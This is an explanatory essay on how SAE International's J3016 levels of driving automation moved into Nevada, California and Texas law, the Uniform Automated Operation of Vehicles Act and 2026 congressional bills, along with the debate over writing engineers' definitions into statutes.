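# How industry-written technical definitions become binding law for AI systems

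## What the SAE levels say and who wrote them

Laws on automated systems often take their key terms from definitions that engineers or companies drafted for their own use. Once a legislature or government agency puts those definitions into a binding text, they determine whom the law covers. The fullest example is J3016, a document from the private engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE offers it for voluntary use, but some legislatures have since written its terms into statutes. Newer laws on artificial intelligence similarly borrow from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the companies that build the most capable AI models.

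### Standards bodies and the force of what they publish

A standards body is an organisation, usually private, whose committees write technical documents that others can choose to adopt. Most of these documents cover routine matters such as screw threads, paper sizes, and test methods for brake fluid. Firms follow them so that parts from different makers fit together, or because their customers insist.

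*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the fourth edition of SAE International's J3016, describes SAE in its foreword as an association of more than 128,000 engineers and related experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. More than 9,000 volunteers write and maintain SAE's documents. Under SAE's rules, they take part as individuals and do not represent their employers. ISO's members, by contrast, are national standards bodies, and each has the right to join any technical committee whose subject interests it.

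These bodies' publications differ from law in who writes them and whom they bind. Legislatures pass statutes, and agencies write regulations under powers that statutes give them. Both are binding. Guidance is an agency's advice on how to comply or its explanation of how it intends to use its powers, and a firm that departs from it does not normally break the law by doing so. A private standards document binds nobody until a contract, regulation or statute incorporates it. A document's name is not a reliable guide to whether it is binding. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are regulations, while SAE labels J3016, commonly called a standard, a "Recommended Practice" and states that its use is "entirely voluntary".

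### Four terms beneath the levels

The *dynamic driving task* is the real-time work of driving in traffic. SAE International lists six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and recognising what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. The task excludes deciding whether, when and by what route to travel. SAE groups the watching and responding together as "object and event detection and response". Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, said in *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021) that her colleagues had tried to draw this part of the task for the public chart of the levels and had given up.

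A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part of the driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking does not count because it acts only for a moment. Old-fashioned cruise control, which holds a speed without responding to the car in front, does not count either.

The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which a manufacturer has designed a system to work. It can be very narrow. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle is designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

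*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or leaves its operational design domain. A person may take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a stop, or the system may stop the vehicle without help. The resulting state is called a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A car on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights flashing is in a minimal risk condition, but the term sometimes also covers a car that has stopped in its lane, so it does not always mean the car is out of traffic.

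### The six levels

At Level 0 a human does all the driving, even if the car gives warnings or brakes in an emergency. At Level 1 a system either steers or controls speed, but not both. A familiar example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises at all times. SAE groups Levels 1 and 2 as "driver support".

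From Level 3 upwards, SAE uses the term *automated driving system*, meaning hardware and software that can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. A Level 3 system does all the driving within set conditions, but a human must take over when asked. A Level 4 system also works within set conditions but performs its own fallback, so everyone in the car is a passenger. Level 5 removes almost all limits on conditions. The system must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could, which excludes flooded roads and white-outs. A car that does not operate outside the US can still qualify as Level 5 if its maker's reasons for the restriction are legal or commercial, not technical.

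| Level and SAE's 2021 name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Human, when asked | Limited |
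| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Levels 2, 3 and 4, the system controls both steering and speed. The levels differ in who watches the road and who acts when the system fails.

At Level 2 the answer to both questions is the driver, even when the driver's hands are off the wheel. General Motors designed its Super Cruise feature for hands-free use, but Wendling still classed it as Level 2 in her interview with Brooke and Visnic. If something falls off the truck ahead, the driver has to respond, and the car may give no warning.

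At Level 3 the system monitors the road. The person in the driver's seat is what SAE International calls a "fallback-ready user", who may look away but must be able to notice a request to take over. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people can notice without having monitored it. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues the request. The user must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a request.

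At Level 4 the system handles both the driving and the fallback. If the person in the driver's seat is asleep when the motorway section ends, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

Level 4 differs from Level 3 in guaranteeing that the vehicle can manage without a human driver. A Level 3 car may well pull over unaided when there is a shoulder. In Wendling's example, it may not manage this on a bridge without one, so it stays at Level 3 however often it succeeds elsewhere. The human who takes over does not have to be in the car. Wendling also described a driverless vehicle stuck behind a double-parked one, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. If someone in an operations centre steers it round with a joystick, that person is driving, and Wendling put the vehicle at Level 3. If the same person only sends instructions and the system carries out the manoeuvre,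 the vehicle is at Level 4, although a bystander could not see the difference.

### One trip, several levels

The levels describe individual features rather than whole cars. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that offers adaptive cruise control (Level 1), highway assistance (Level 2), a traffic-jam feature for motorways (Level 3) and automated valet parking (Level 4).

Suppose its owner drives to a shopping centre. She sets off at Level 0, with nothing switched on. On a faster road she turns on adaptive cruise control and is at Level 1, still steering. On the motorway she turns on highway assistance, and the car steers too, but this is only Level 2, so she has to keep watching the road. In heavy traffic she switches to the jam feature. She is now at Level 3 and may read her messages, but not sleep. When the jam clears, the car has reached the edge of that feature's operational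 design domain, so it prompts her to take over. She drives the rest of the way herself, gets out at the entrance, and sends the empty car to park itself at Level 4.

She has been a driver, a fallback-ready user, a driver again and finally a "dispatcher", all in one car and probably with much of the same hardware. The car therefore has no single level. For a car with a Level 3 automated driving system (ADS), SAE recommends the term "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle", and for a car that is using the system, "Level 3 ADS-operated vehicle". The distinction matters when a legislature has to decide whether a rule applies to every car with the feature or only while the feature is running.

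### Who wrote it, and how it has changed

SAE's On-Road Automated Driving committee, through a task force on definitions, is responsible for J3016, the best-known case of engineers' language moving into law. SAE International acknowledges that the task force largely adopted the levels from *Legal consequences of an increase in vehicle automation*, a legal study by Tom Gasser and colleagues that the German Federal Highway Research Institute, a public body, published in 2013. The task force added a sixth level for full automation, renamed the others to fit, and supplied supporting terms such as the dynamic driving task.

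SAE International (2014) issued the first edition of *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* that January as an "Information Report". It fully defined only conditional, high and full automation, and used the lower levels as points of reference. In September 2016 SAE International (2016) upgraded the document to a Recommended Practice, defined all six levels in detail, and largely replaced the loose term "driving mode" with "operational design domain". The level names and numbers stayed the same. The June 2018 edition, according to SAE International (2018), added several terms and corrected a few errors.

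That same year SAE and ISO formed a joint working group, which produced the April 2021 edition. In August ISO published a technically equivalent version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), numbered PAS 22736. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that she believed ISO's wish to harmonise with SAE had driven the project. She conceded that the earlier text contained a fair amount of North American jargon because its main authors were American.

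Some changes between editions altered the substance of the definitions. The 2016 edition defined a minimal risk condition as "a condition" to which a user or a system might bring the vehicle, while the 2021 edition required a stable, stopped condition. In 2016, a vehicle designed to be driven only by an automated driving system had to be at Level 4 or 5. The 2021 edition also allows Level 3 if the fallback-ready user is outside the vehicle. A legislature that copied these definitions in 2017 would therefore have enacted a different law from one that copied them in 2022.

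SAE International (2026) published a newer edition on 20 September 2026, with 52 pages, up from 41 in 2021 and 30 in 2016. The levels are still numbered 0 to 5, but plainer descriptions have replaced their short names. For example, "Partial Driving Automation" in the 2021 text is now described as a system that helps with both steering and speed while the driver supervises all the time and steps in when necessary. SAE warns in capital letters that these descriptions are not the definitions, so a legislator who copies one into a bill will not be using SAE's definition. On the ISO side, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2023), a project page from Germany's national standards body, lists August 2023 as the start of a revision.

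SAE's rules call for a review of every technical report at least once every five years, so further change is routine. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024), a tenth-anniversary history published by SAE, describes how the subject matter has grown from shared technical vocabulary to the roles of human users, and then to fleet operations and remote assistance centres.

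### What SAE says the document is for

SAE has been careful to disclaim authority. The 2021 edition of J3016 describes the levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". Clause 8.1 states that the document imposes no requirements and does not judge how well a system performs. Failing to meet the definition of Level 4 does not make a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe". The 2026 edition adds that J3016 is not a safety standard. In her interview with Brooke and Visnic, Wendling called it a convention that "could be other than it is".

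Clause 8.3 also defines the levels as categories rather than ranks, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3, and there is no Level 2.5. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and SAE International points out that a Level 3 car for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build. Still, people can easily read a scale from 0 to 5 as a ranking, and SAE itself lists "a step-wise progression through the levels" among its improvements on the German scheme.

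Despite the disclaimers, SAE has since at least 2016 listed "answering questions of scope when it comes to developing laws, policies, regulations, and standards" among its reasons for standardising the levels. Questions of scope concern whom and what a law covers. SAE also set out to make the document useful in law, the media and public discourse, although Wendling described it in 2021 as an engineering standard "not really aimed at the general public". Kim (2026) observes in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* that the document's audience now extends well beyond technical experts, but its language is still suited to them.

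The mismatch is easiest to see in the word "driving". In the full text, the committee avoids the verb "drive" and cautions that "driver" and "operate" may have legal meanings different from its technical ones. But the one-page chart for the public, SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), uses the verb in a statement to the person behind the wheel that a court might well disagree with. For Levels 3 to 5, it reads, "You are not driving when these automated driving features are engaged".

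Both halves of SAE's account can be true, because a definition imposes no requirements until someone attaches a consequence to it. Among engineers, moving a feature from Level 2 to Level 3 changes a label, which the manufacturer assigns based on what it designed the feature to do. Once a statute applies only to Level 3 and above, the same move determines whether a company needs a permit or who is responsible for a crash, so the committee's choice of where to draw the line has legal effects.

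Opinion on whether lawmakers should let that happen divides roughly three ways. Some think law should adopt the engineers' definitions, so that builders and regulators mean the same thing by the same words. Others think law should define legal responsibility in its own terms, since who must answer for a crash is a different question from what was steering at the time. A third group worries less about the wording than about who writes it, and argues that private drafting needs public control whatever the definitions say.

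## How the levels entered statutes

The levels have more of a legal origin than SAE's disclaimers suggest. Tom Gasser's group, working for the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), sorted driving automation into categories to ask whether a driver could legally use each one under German traffic law. The group found that a driver who kept watching the road could, but that one who looked away and relied on a more capable system would breach duties that German law then placed on every driver. SAE's engineers adopted the categories but not the legal question. A little over three years later, American state legislators wrote the levels into statutes.

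### From BASt to federal policy

BASt had five categories: driver only, assisted, partially automated, highly automated and fully automated. SAE kept the first three almost unchanged as Levels 0 to 2 and renamed the other two, which can still confuse readers of the older literature. The German "highly automated" is SAE's Level 3, or "conditional" automation, and the German "fully automated" is Level 4, or "high" automation.

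The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own scale, from 0 to 4, in a preliminary policy statement in May 2013. The lower levels matched fairly well with those SAE was about to publish, but the top level did not. NHTSA's Level 4 meant a car that could drive itself for an entire trip, which covered all of SAE's Level 5 and much of its Level 4. After SAE issued its first edition in January 2014, an engineer and an official could use "Level 4" to mean different cars. *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, an article on Mobility Engineering Tech, a trade site run by SAE's media arm, reports that some people in the industry and the press mistook the agency's language for a competing standard, or even a joint one.

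The US Department of Transportation dropped NHTSA's scale in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of 20 September 2016. The policy made manufacturers responsible for determining each system's level "in conformity with SAE International's published definitions", for both test and production vehicles. NHTSA would review the manufacturers' choices and advise them if it disagreed.

All of this was guidance. The department asked carmakers to report voluntarily on how they had followed it and left open whether a later rule would make the reports compulsory. Using another scale was legal, but NHTSA had withdrawn the only official alternative just as the states were getting interested. In the US the federal government regulates vehicle design, while the states license drivers, register vehicles and write the rules of the road. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at the research firm IHS Markit, told Mobility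 Engineering Tech that the decision gave industry, advocates, and state and local governments a clearer framework for their discussions. A state legislator drafting a driverless-car bill in 2017 now had a federal document that referred to one set of definitions.

SAE was still revising its definitions, however. The department referred to "published definitions" without specifying an edition, and SAE issued a heavily rewritten one ten days later, on 30 September. Nevada's legislators put that later date into their statute.

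### Nevada cites the document

Nevada's 2011 law, among the first of its kind, defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a person's active intervention. Definitions based on equipment become outdated because ordinary cars soon acquire the same equipment. Legislators amended the text in 2013 and again in 2017, when they replaced the description with a citation to the industry standard that defines the levels.

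The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 482A* now defines an autonomous vehicle as a motor vehicle with an automated driving system "designed to function" at "level 3, 4 or 5 pursuant to SAE J3016". The term "automated driving system" also "has the meaning ascribed to it in SAE J3016". The chapter does not explain what Level 3 is, so a motorist, police officer or judge who wants to know has to look it up in SAE's document.

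A car's level determines which of Nevada's rules apply to it. The chapter does not cover Level 2 cars. A Level 3 car is covered and needs a human operator seated where he or she can take immediate manual control. A Level 4 or 5 vehicle is "fully autonomous" and may travel with nobody in it, as long as it can reach a minimal risk condition when its system fails. While the system is driving such a vehicle, Nevada's traffic laws may not be read as requiring a human driver. The state's insurance and crash-reporting duties for companies that test these vehicles depend on the same definition.

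In Nevada, the line between Level 3 and Level 4, which SAE calls descriptive, determines whether a car needs a person in it. The statute says "designed to function", so the classification depends on how the maker designed the system and not directly on the system's record on the road.

Nevada's legislators borrowed some of SAE's definitions but wrote their own versions of "dynamic driving task", "operational design domain" and "minimal risk condition". As a result, the chapter contains two definitions of "dynamic driving task". SAE defines an automated driving system by its ability to perform the dynamic driving task, so by using SAE's definition of the system, the chapter also adopts SAE's definition of the task. Nevada's own definition, the only one written out in the chapter, applies elsewhere. The two are close, and the difference may never matter in court.

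Nevada's definition differs more from SAE's for "minimal risk condition", a term the Nevada Legislature took from SAE but defined more narrowly. Nevada's definition applies only when a vehicle is operating without a human driver and its automated driving system has failed. The vehicle must then achieve "a reasonably safe state", which may or may not involve stopping. SAE's definition covers any trip that cannot or should not continue, whether because of a failed sensor or a blizzard.

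The chapter also defines "SAE J3016" as the edition of 30 September 2016, or a later edition that the state's motor vehicle department approves by regulation.

### The Uniform Act copies the wording

The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the state governments, drafts model statutes for the states to adopt. In July 2019 it approved the *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, which covers the deployment of automated vehicles on public roads but not testing or remote driving. The reporter, who does most of the drafting on such a project, was Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor in South Carolina who has also written on SAE's terminology.

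None of the Act's fourteen definitions contains a level. An automated-driving system is hardware and software "collectively capable of performing the entire dynamic driving task" for a sustained period, and an automated vehicle is "a motor vehicle with an automated-driving system". The first definition is plainly SAE's language. J3016 appears only in the official comments, where the drafters call the 2018 edition "the leading definitional document for automated driving" and explain that they borrowed from it with "changes for legal or functional clarity". A state that enacts the Act therefore adopts much of SAE's vocabulary without citing SAE.

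Some of the changes are small. SAE avoids the phrase "automated vehicle" because it does not clearly distinguish ADS-equipped vehicles from ADS-operated ones. The drafters used the phrase anyway, because NHTSA, many states and the United Nations already used it, and added a separate term, "automated operation", for a car that is using the system. They also made the list of tasks in the dynamic driving task exhaustive, so that a court could not add to it.

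The Act also deliberately departs from engineering usage by treating automated operation as lasting until a human driver or operator ends it. If the system breaks down halfway along a motorway, an engineer would say that automated driving has stopped. In law it continues, so the company that registered itself as the car's legal driver keeps that role until somebody takes over.

The Act sets its limits without using the level numbers. At the lower end, it excludes a feature that steers, brakes and accelerates if the designers expected a human driver to watch the road. This leaves out Level 2, as Nevada's numbers do. At the upper end, the drafters invented the term "completely automated trip" for a trip that the system drives from departure to arrival. The system's makers must have designed it to achieve a minimal risk condition. A person who takes such a trip needs no driving licence.

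The Uniform Act differs from the SAE levels in how it treats a car that can drive itself only on freeways. If the car handles its own fallback, SAE would put it at Level 4, and in Nevada it would be "fully autonomous", but under the Uniform Act its owner still needs a licence. According to the Act's comments, a driveway, a kerb outside an office or a space in a parking garage can be a destination, but a freeway shoulder generally is not, so a car that pulls over before the freeway ends has not completed the trip. Stopping for a severe blizzard does not mean the passenger needs a licence, because the delay was unforeseeable.

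This seems the better line for deciding who needs a licence, because a level describes what a feature does while it is switched on, and a licensing rule also has to cover the rest of the journey. Nevada's law reaches a similar result less directly. It waives the need for a human driver only while the system is driving, so anyone who takes the wheel at the exit counts as an ordinary driver again.

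A judge could still use J3016 to decide a case under a statute that never mentions it. In its comments, the Uniform Law Commission recommends the document as an aid to interpreting the terms borrowed from it. The Commission gives the example of a system that fails, which is still an automated driving system because J3016 defines such systems by their asserted capabilities, not their success.

### California puts the levels in regulations

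Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a human's active physical control or monitoring. That definition does not use levels. The levels appear in the detailed permit rules written by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The version that took effect in April 2018 tied permits to Levels 3, 4 and 5 as defined in the 2016 edition of J3016. The department incorporated that edition by reference, meaning it gave the document legal force by naming it.

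A company thus needed a California permit to test a Level 3 prototype but not a Level 2 one, much as if the legislature had written the levels into the statute. Nevada's legislators did vote on Levels 3, 4 and 5, whereas California's voted on a general description, and officials later decided that SAE's levels were a good way to apply it. Regulations bind companies just as statutes do, but an agency can amend them without going back to the legislature.

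The number of states using each technique is hard to determine. In 2019 the Uniform Law Commission wrote only that "several" states had adapted SAE's terms, and an exact count would depend on how the states were classified. Nevada, for example, uses both techniques, citing J3016 for some terms and writing out definitions for others.

A count could also be too low, as Texas shows. In 2017 its legislators defined an automated driving system as one that can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis, along with any fallback manoeuvres, without human intervention or supervision. The definition uses no level numbers, but it excludes Level 3 systems because they don't perform their own fallback, so in practice it starts at Level 4. A search of the statutes for "J3016" or "Level 4" could miss it, although the phrase "dynamic driving task" shows that the drafters drew on J3016.

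Texas legislators have since added rules for driverless vehicles through Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025. The law took effect in late May 2026, as ABC13 Houston reported in *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Operators must now hold an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles and have a camera on board each vehicle, among other requirements. The department can amend, suspend, restrict or revoke the authorisation of an operator who breaks the rules, and the public can file complaints on its website.

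### The SELF DRIVE bill

Congress has tried three times to pass the SELF DRIVE Act, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. The 2017 and 2021 versions did not become law, and Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released the third as a draft in January 2026. Sidley noted that, if enacted, it would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles, and federal law would incorporate SAE's levels for the first time.

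The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which Latta introduced as H.R. 7390 on 5 February, has its own definitions of the dynamic driving task, the operational design domain and the minimal risk condition, all close to SAE's. But it cites the April 2021 edition of J3016 for the meanings of "Level 3", "Level 4" and "Level 5". A system must satisfy the written definition and also be at one of those three levels.

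| | Nevada, 2017 | Uniform Act, 2019 | SELF DRIVE bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system | "has the meaning ascribed to it in SAE J3016" | "collectively capable of performing the entire dynamic driving task" for a sustained period | Similar words, limited to systems that meet "the definition of Level 3, Level 4, or Level 5" |
| Vehicle covered | One with a system "designed to function" at Level 3, 4 or 5 | "a motor vehicle with an automated-driving system" | "any motor vehicle equipped with an automated driving system" |
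| Minimal risk condition | "a reasonably safe state", which may include a complete stop | "a condition" that reduces the risk of a crash | "a stable, stopped condition" |
| Edition of J3016 | September 2016, or a later one the state approves | None in the definitions; the comments use 2018 | April 2021 |

The row on the minimal risk condition shows that copying from different SAE editions can change whether the same maneuver meets the definition. Suppose a car loses a sensor and crawls along the hard shoulder to the next exit with its lights flashing. In Nevada, that might well count as a reasonably safe state. It might also count under the Uniform Act, which keeps SAE's older, open wording and includes a comment that circumstances may demand more or less than parking on the shoulder. Under the federal bill, the car would not have reached a minimal risk condition until it stopped.

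The bill's written definitions apply "except as provided in paragraph (2)", and paragraph (2) requires the Secretary of Transportation to use the April 2021 J3016 definition for any term on the list. On a plain reading, the Secretary would have to follow SAE's wording over the bill's own wherever the two differ. They differ on "ADS-dedicated vehicle", which means one that only its automated system drives in normal use. The bill requires such a vehicle to be at Level 4 or 5, while SAE's 2021 edition also allows Level 3 with a remote fallback-ready user.

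That could matter to a manufacturer, because the bill would exempt ADS-dedicated vehicles from safety standards that require controls meant only for a human driver. These vehicles would still have to give any occupants a way to stop safely and get out. If SAE's definition prevailed, a company with a remotely supervised Level 3 vehicle might argue that it could also leave out the steering wheel. The overlap may be a mistake that a later draft would fix. As the bill stands, though, Congress would be voting on definitions that a private committee's document could override.

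The levels would carry heavier consequences under this bill than they do in Nevada. A manufacturer could not sell a vehicle with an automated driving system until it had prepared a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. For a Level 3 system, the manufacturer would have to explain in the safety case how the car gives its user enough time to take over, and for Level 4 or 5, how the car reaches a minimal risk condition. Regulators would not approve the safety case in advance. Sidley explained that in return for preparing one, the manufacturer would gain protection from state bans on selling the system. Level 2 systems would not need a safety case and would not be protected from such bans.

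In written testimony for the House subcommittee's hearing of 13 January, Brooks (2026) objected that the draft would make SAE's levels "the de facto federal classification system for automated vehicles", and expressed "significant concerns" about it. The drafters still kept the levels in the bill that Latta introduced. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a full replacement text dated 8 February, changed parts of the safety case but kept the references to the April 2021 edition.

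### Two larger bills

The subcommittee sent H.R. 7390 to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by 12 votes to 11, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket. The bill then stalled. The obvious way to advance it was to add it to a larger transport bill, and in 2026 there were two that could have included it.

One was the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, H.R. 7389, a broad package on recalls, repairs and vehicle safety. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 48 to 1, according to Congress Docket. Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote* reported that it was on its way to the House floor. The committee did not include the SELF DRIVE provisions.

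SAE's levels got into that package anyway. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated 19 May, defines Levels 2 to 5 based on the April 2021 edition. Including Level 2 is new. The text would create a federal category of "partially automated driving system" for cars that still need a driver to watch the road, mainly so that Congress could require better consumer information about them. The text is also more carefully drafted than the SELF DRIVE bill. Its instruction to use SAE's definitions covers only the level terms, and the Secretary may adopt a different definition. If this package passed and the SELF DRIVE bill did not, the levels would still enter federal statute, but without the safety case.

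The other candidate was the BUILD America 250 Act, H.R. 8870, a five-year, $580 billion bill to renew federal transport programmes. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), written by three lawyers at Holland & Knight, describes the bill's rules for automated trucks and buses. The title is misleading because only the committee had voted, as the article's own text makes clear.

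The truck provisions rely on J3016 more openly than H.R. 7390 does. They define "automated driving system" but leave other key terms to J3016 and to later editions that the Secretary of Transportation adopts. A human fallback driver would have to sit in the driver's seat of any Level 3 truck, so the truck could not rely on the remote standby user that SAE added to Level 3 in 2021. The committee used SAE's category but added its own rule, which is perhaps the simplest way for lawmakers to use a technical definition without accepting everything it allows.

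Peters and colleagues reported in June that the Energy and Commerce Committee's leaders still hoped to get the SELF DRIVE bill into the final transport package, and that a Senate committee was reportedly working on legislation covering both cars and trucks. Davis (2026) wrote on 6 November, in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, that the full House had never debated or voted on the package, the BUILD Act, and was unlikely to do so in the fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress. Davis writes for Transportation for America, a campaign group that wants the bill dropped, but the public record confirms that no vote took place. Congress had meanwhile extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December, as Obando (2026) reported in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*.

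### What is law in December 2026

No federal statute yet defines a vehicle by its SAE level. The three House bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass them first. The Uniform Act binds people only in states that enact it. The 2016 federal policy was nonbinding guidance.

The rules that bind companies are mostly state law. Nevada puts the level numbers in the statute itself, California puts them in regulations, and Texas has required authorisation since May. A company that runs the same vehicle in all three states has to satisfy three separate definitions of roughly the same thing.

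The one federal exception is NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, which is neither a statute nor an ordinary regulation. Since 2021 it has required manufacturers to report crashes that involve vehicles with automated driving systems. Brooks described the agency's crash reporting as covering vehicles "at SAE Level 3 and above". The SELF DRIVE bill would replace the order with a national crash database, so in this respect Congress would be putting into statute a threshold that the agency already enforces.

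Davis expects the fight to resume in 2027 because Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the House transportation committee, wants to start from the BUILD Act's text. If Latta's bill also comes back unchanged, its sponsors will be asking Congress to enact the levels from SAE's April 2021 edition, which SAE replaced in September 2026.

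## The case for writing engineers' definitions into law

Legislators do not have to use SAE's definitions. Nevada's legislators wrote their own in 2011 and replaced them six years later. People who favour adopting the engineers' text argue mainly that law and engineering use many of the same words to mean different things, and that these differences should be found before a statute is written. They also expect a common vocabulary to make it cheaper to sell the same vehicle in many states.

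### One word, several meanings

Bryant Walker Smith, who drafted much of the Uniform Act, stated the argument in the title of his 2015 chapter, *Lawyers and Engineers Should Speak the Same Robot Language*, in the collection *Robot Law*. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, Smith describes the chapter's subject as systems, language, use and users, which are concepts both professions already work with. This overlap is part of the problem, because a lawyer and an engineer who both say "control" may not notice that they mean different things by it.

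In *Automation*, a set of lecture slides, Smith takes the example of "control" from the road traffic treaties. Under the 1949 Geneva Convention, drivers "shall at all times be able to control their vehicles". An engineer would say that a system controls a car's speed if it measures the speed, compares it with a target and corrects the difference, whether or not anyone is in the car. A lawyer may read the treaty as requiring a person who has authority over the vehicle and can step in. A driverless car that works perfectly might therefore comply with the treaty under the engineer's definition but not under the lawyer's.

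"Driving" is no easier to define. Smith's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, tells readers that they are still driving if they have to pay attention. It then adds that the word has a broader meaning in J3016 and may have a broader one in law too, so even a guide meant to be simple gives the word as many as three meanings in one paragraph.

Even the word "standard" causes confusion, because lawyers and engineers use it differently. Mueller and Yoo (2025) explain in *Taking Standards Seriously* that lawyers traditionally contrast a standard with a rule. A duty not to drive unreasonably fast is a standard, and a limit of 60 miles per hour is a rule. Engineering standards are specific and fixed in advance, so in a lawyer's terms they are rules. A lawyer and an engineer who agree that Congress should "set standards" for automated cars may have different kinds of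 requirements in mind.

Letendre (2020), in *Translating Geek Speak for Lawyers*, makes the same complaint about autonomous weapons. Lawyers lose interest when someone brings up control theory, and engineers stop listening when someone mentions international law. Even specialists in automated driving don't always use terms consistently. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, found people using "autonomous", "automated", "self-driving", "robotic" and "driverless" interchangeably. J3016 is useful to lawyers because a committee spent years fixing the meanings of its terms.

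Once the meanings are fixed, a lawyer can hold a company to them. According to Smith's guide, a developer who states a feature's level and operational design domain is making "a promise to the public" about what the feature can do. In *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, Smith (2025) argues that developers, including Tesla, and regulators broadly agree that "self-driving" fits only a system whose user need not pay attention. He calls this conclusion foundational to several legal proceedings under way around the world.

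All of this is a good argument for a shared language, but not for having engineers write it, since they could equally well adopt the lawyers' terms. To prefer SAE's text, a legislator also needs some reason to think the alternatives are worse.

### When legislators write their own

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* gives a recent example. The proposed GUARD Act of 2026 would have US intelligence agencies assess whether certain humanoid and four-legged robots belong on a federal list of communications equipment that poses a security risk. Its sponsors defined these robots as machines that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs", so the bill would not cover a robot with six legs. Nevada's 2011 definition, which was based on equipment, had a similar weakness.

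Legislators who paraphrase the engineers' definitions risk changing their meaning. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, a carmakers' guide to the SAE scale, describes Level 4 as a level at which "the driver is not allowed to intervene". SAE's definition has no such condition, so a Level 4 motorway feature can let an owner who wants to drive take over. If a legislator copied the carmakers' sentence into a bill, a car with that feature would no longer qualify as Level 4. Citing SAE's standard, J3016, directly avoids this problem.

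Engineers' definitions are not always better, though. The Foundation for American Innovation also complains that ISO's robot vocabulary is little help in judging how autonomous a robot is. Legislators therefore have to judge each document separately, and J3016 is unusually detailed.

### Advice to the states and to Congress

*Preparing your State Today for the Automated Vehicles of Tomorrow*, a short guide from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, recommends that states adopt J3016 as "the current consensus standard". Its stated goal, like Smith's, is effective communication between engineers and lawyers. The guide also advises states to use ordinary legislation and regulation instead of binding frameworks that rest on executive orders or agency guidance.

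Reason also wants states to exempt automated vehicles from vehicle code provisions that require mirrors, mufflers and windshields, and from those in some states that forbid trucks to follow one another closely in a platoon. Definitions matter so much to people who want lighter regulation because an exemption has to specify which vehicles it covers, and under a loose definition an ordinary car with driver assistance might qualify.

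J3016 supplies only part of that boundary. Reason also wants states to treat small, slow shuttles and delivery vehicles differently from highway vehicles, because the risks differ. The levels do not make this distinction, since a campus shuttle and a 40-ton truck can both be Level 4. A state that took all of Reason's advice would have to add its own categories.

In February 2026, Jeff Farrah made a similar case to a Senate committee on behalf of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Zoox, Ford and Uber. He said that J3016 "has been adopted industry wide" and called its distinctions "vital" (Farrah 2026, *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*). Tens of millions of vehicles now have driver assistance, and the association's members do not want the public or Congress to confuse those vehicles with theirs.

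Farrah also used SAE's terms to state what the industry wants. Vehicles driven only by a Level 4 or 5 system would no longer need manual controls, and Level 4 and 5 trucks could cross state lines with no human on board. In return, manufacturers would explain in a safety case how such systems reach a minimal risk condition "as defined by SAE J3016". His members would gain a good deal from these definitions, which is a reason to treat his praise with caution but does not make the definitions wrong.

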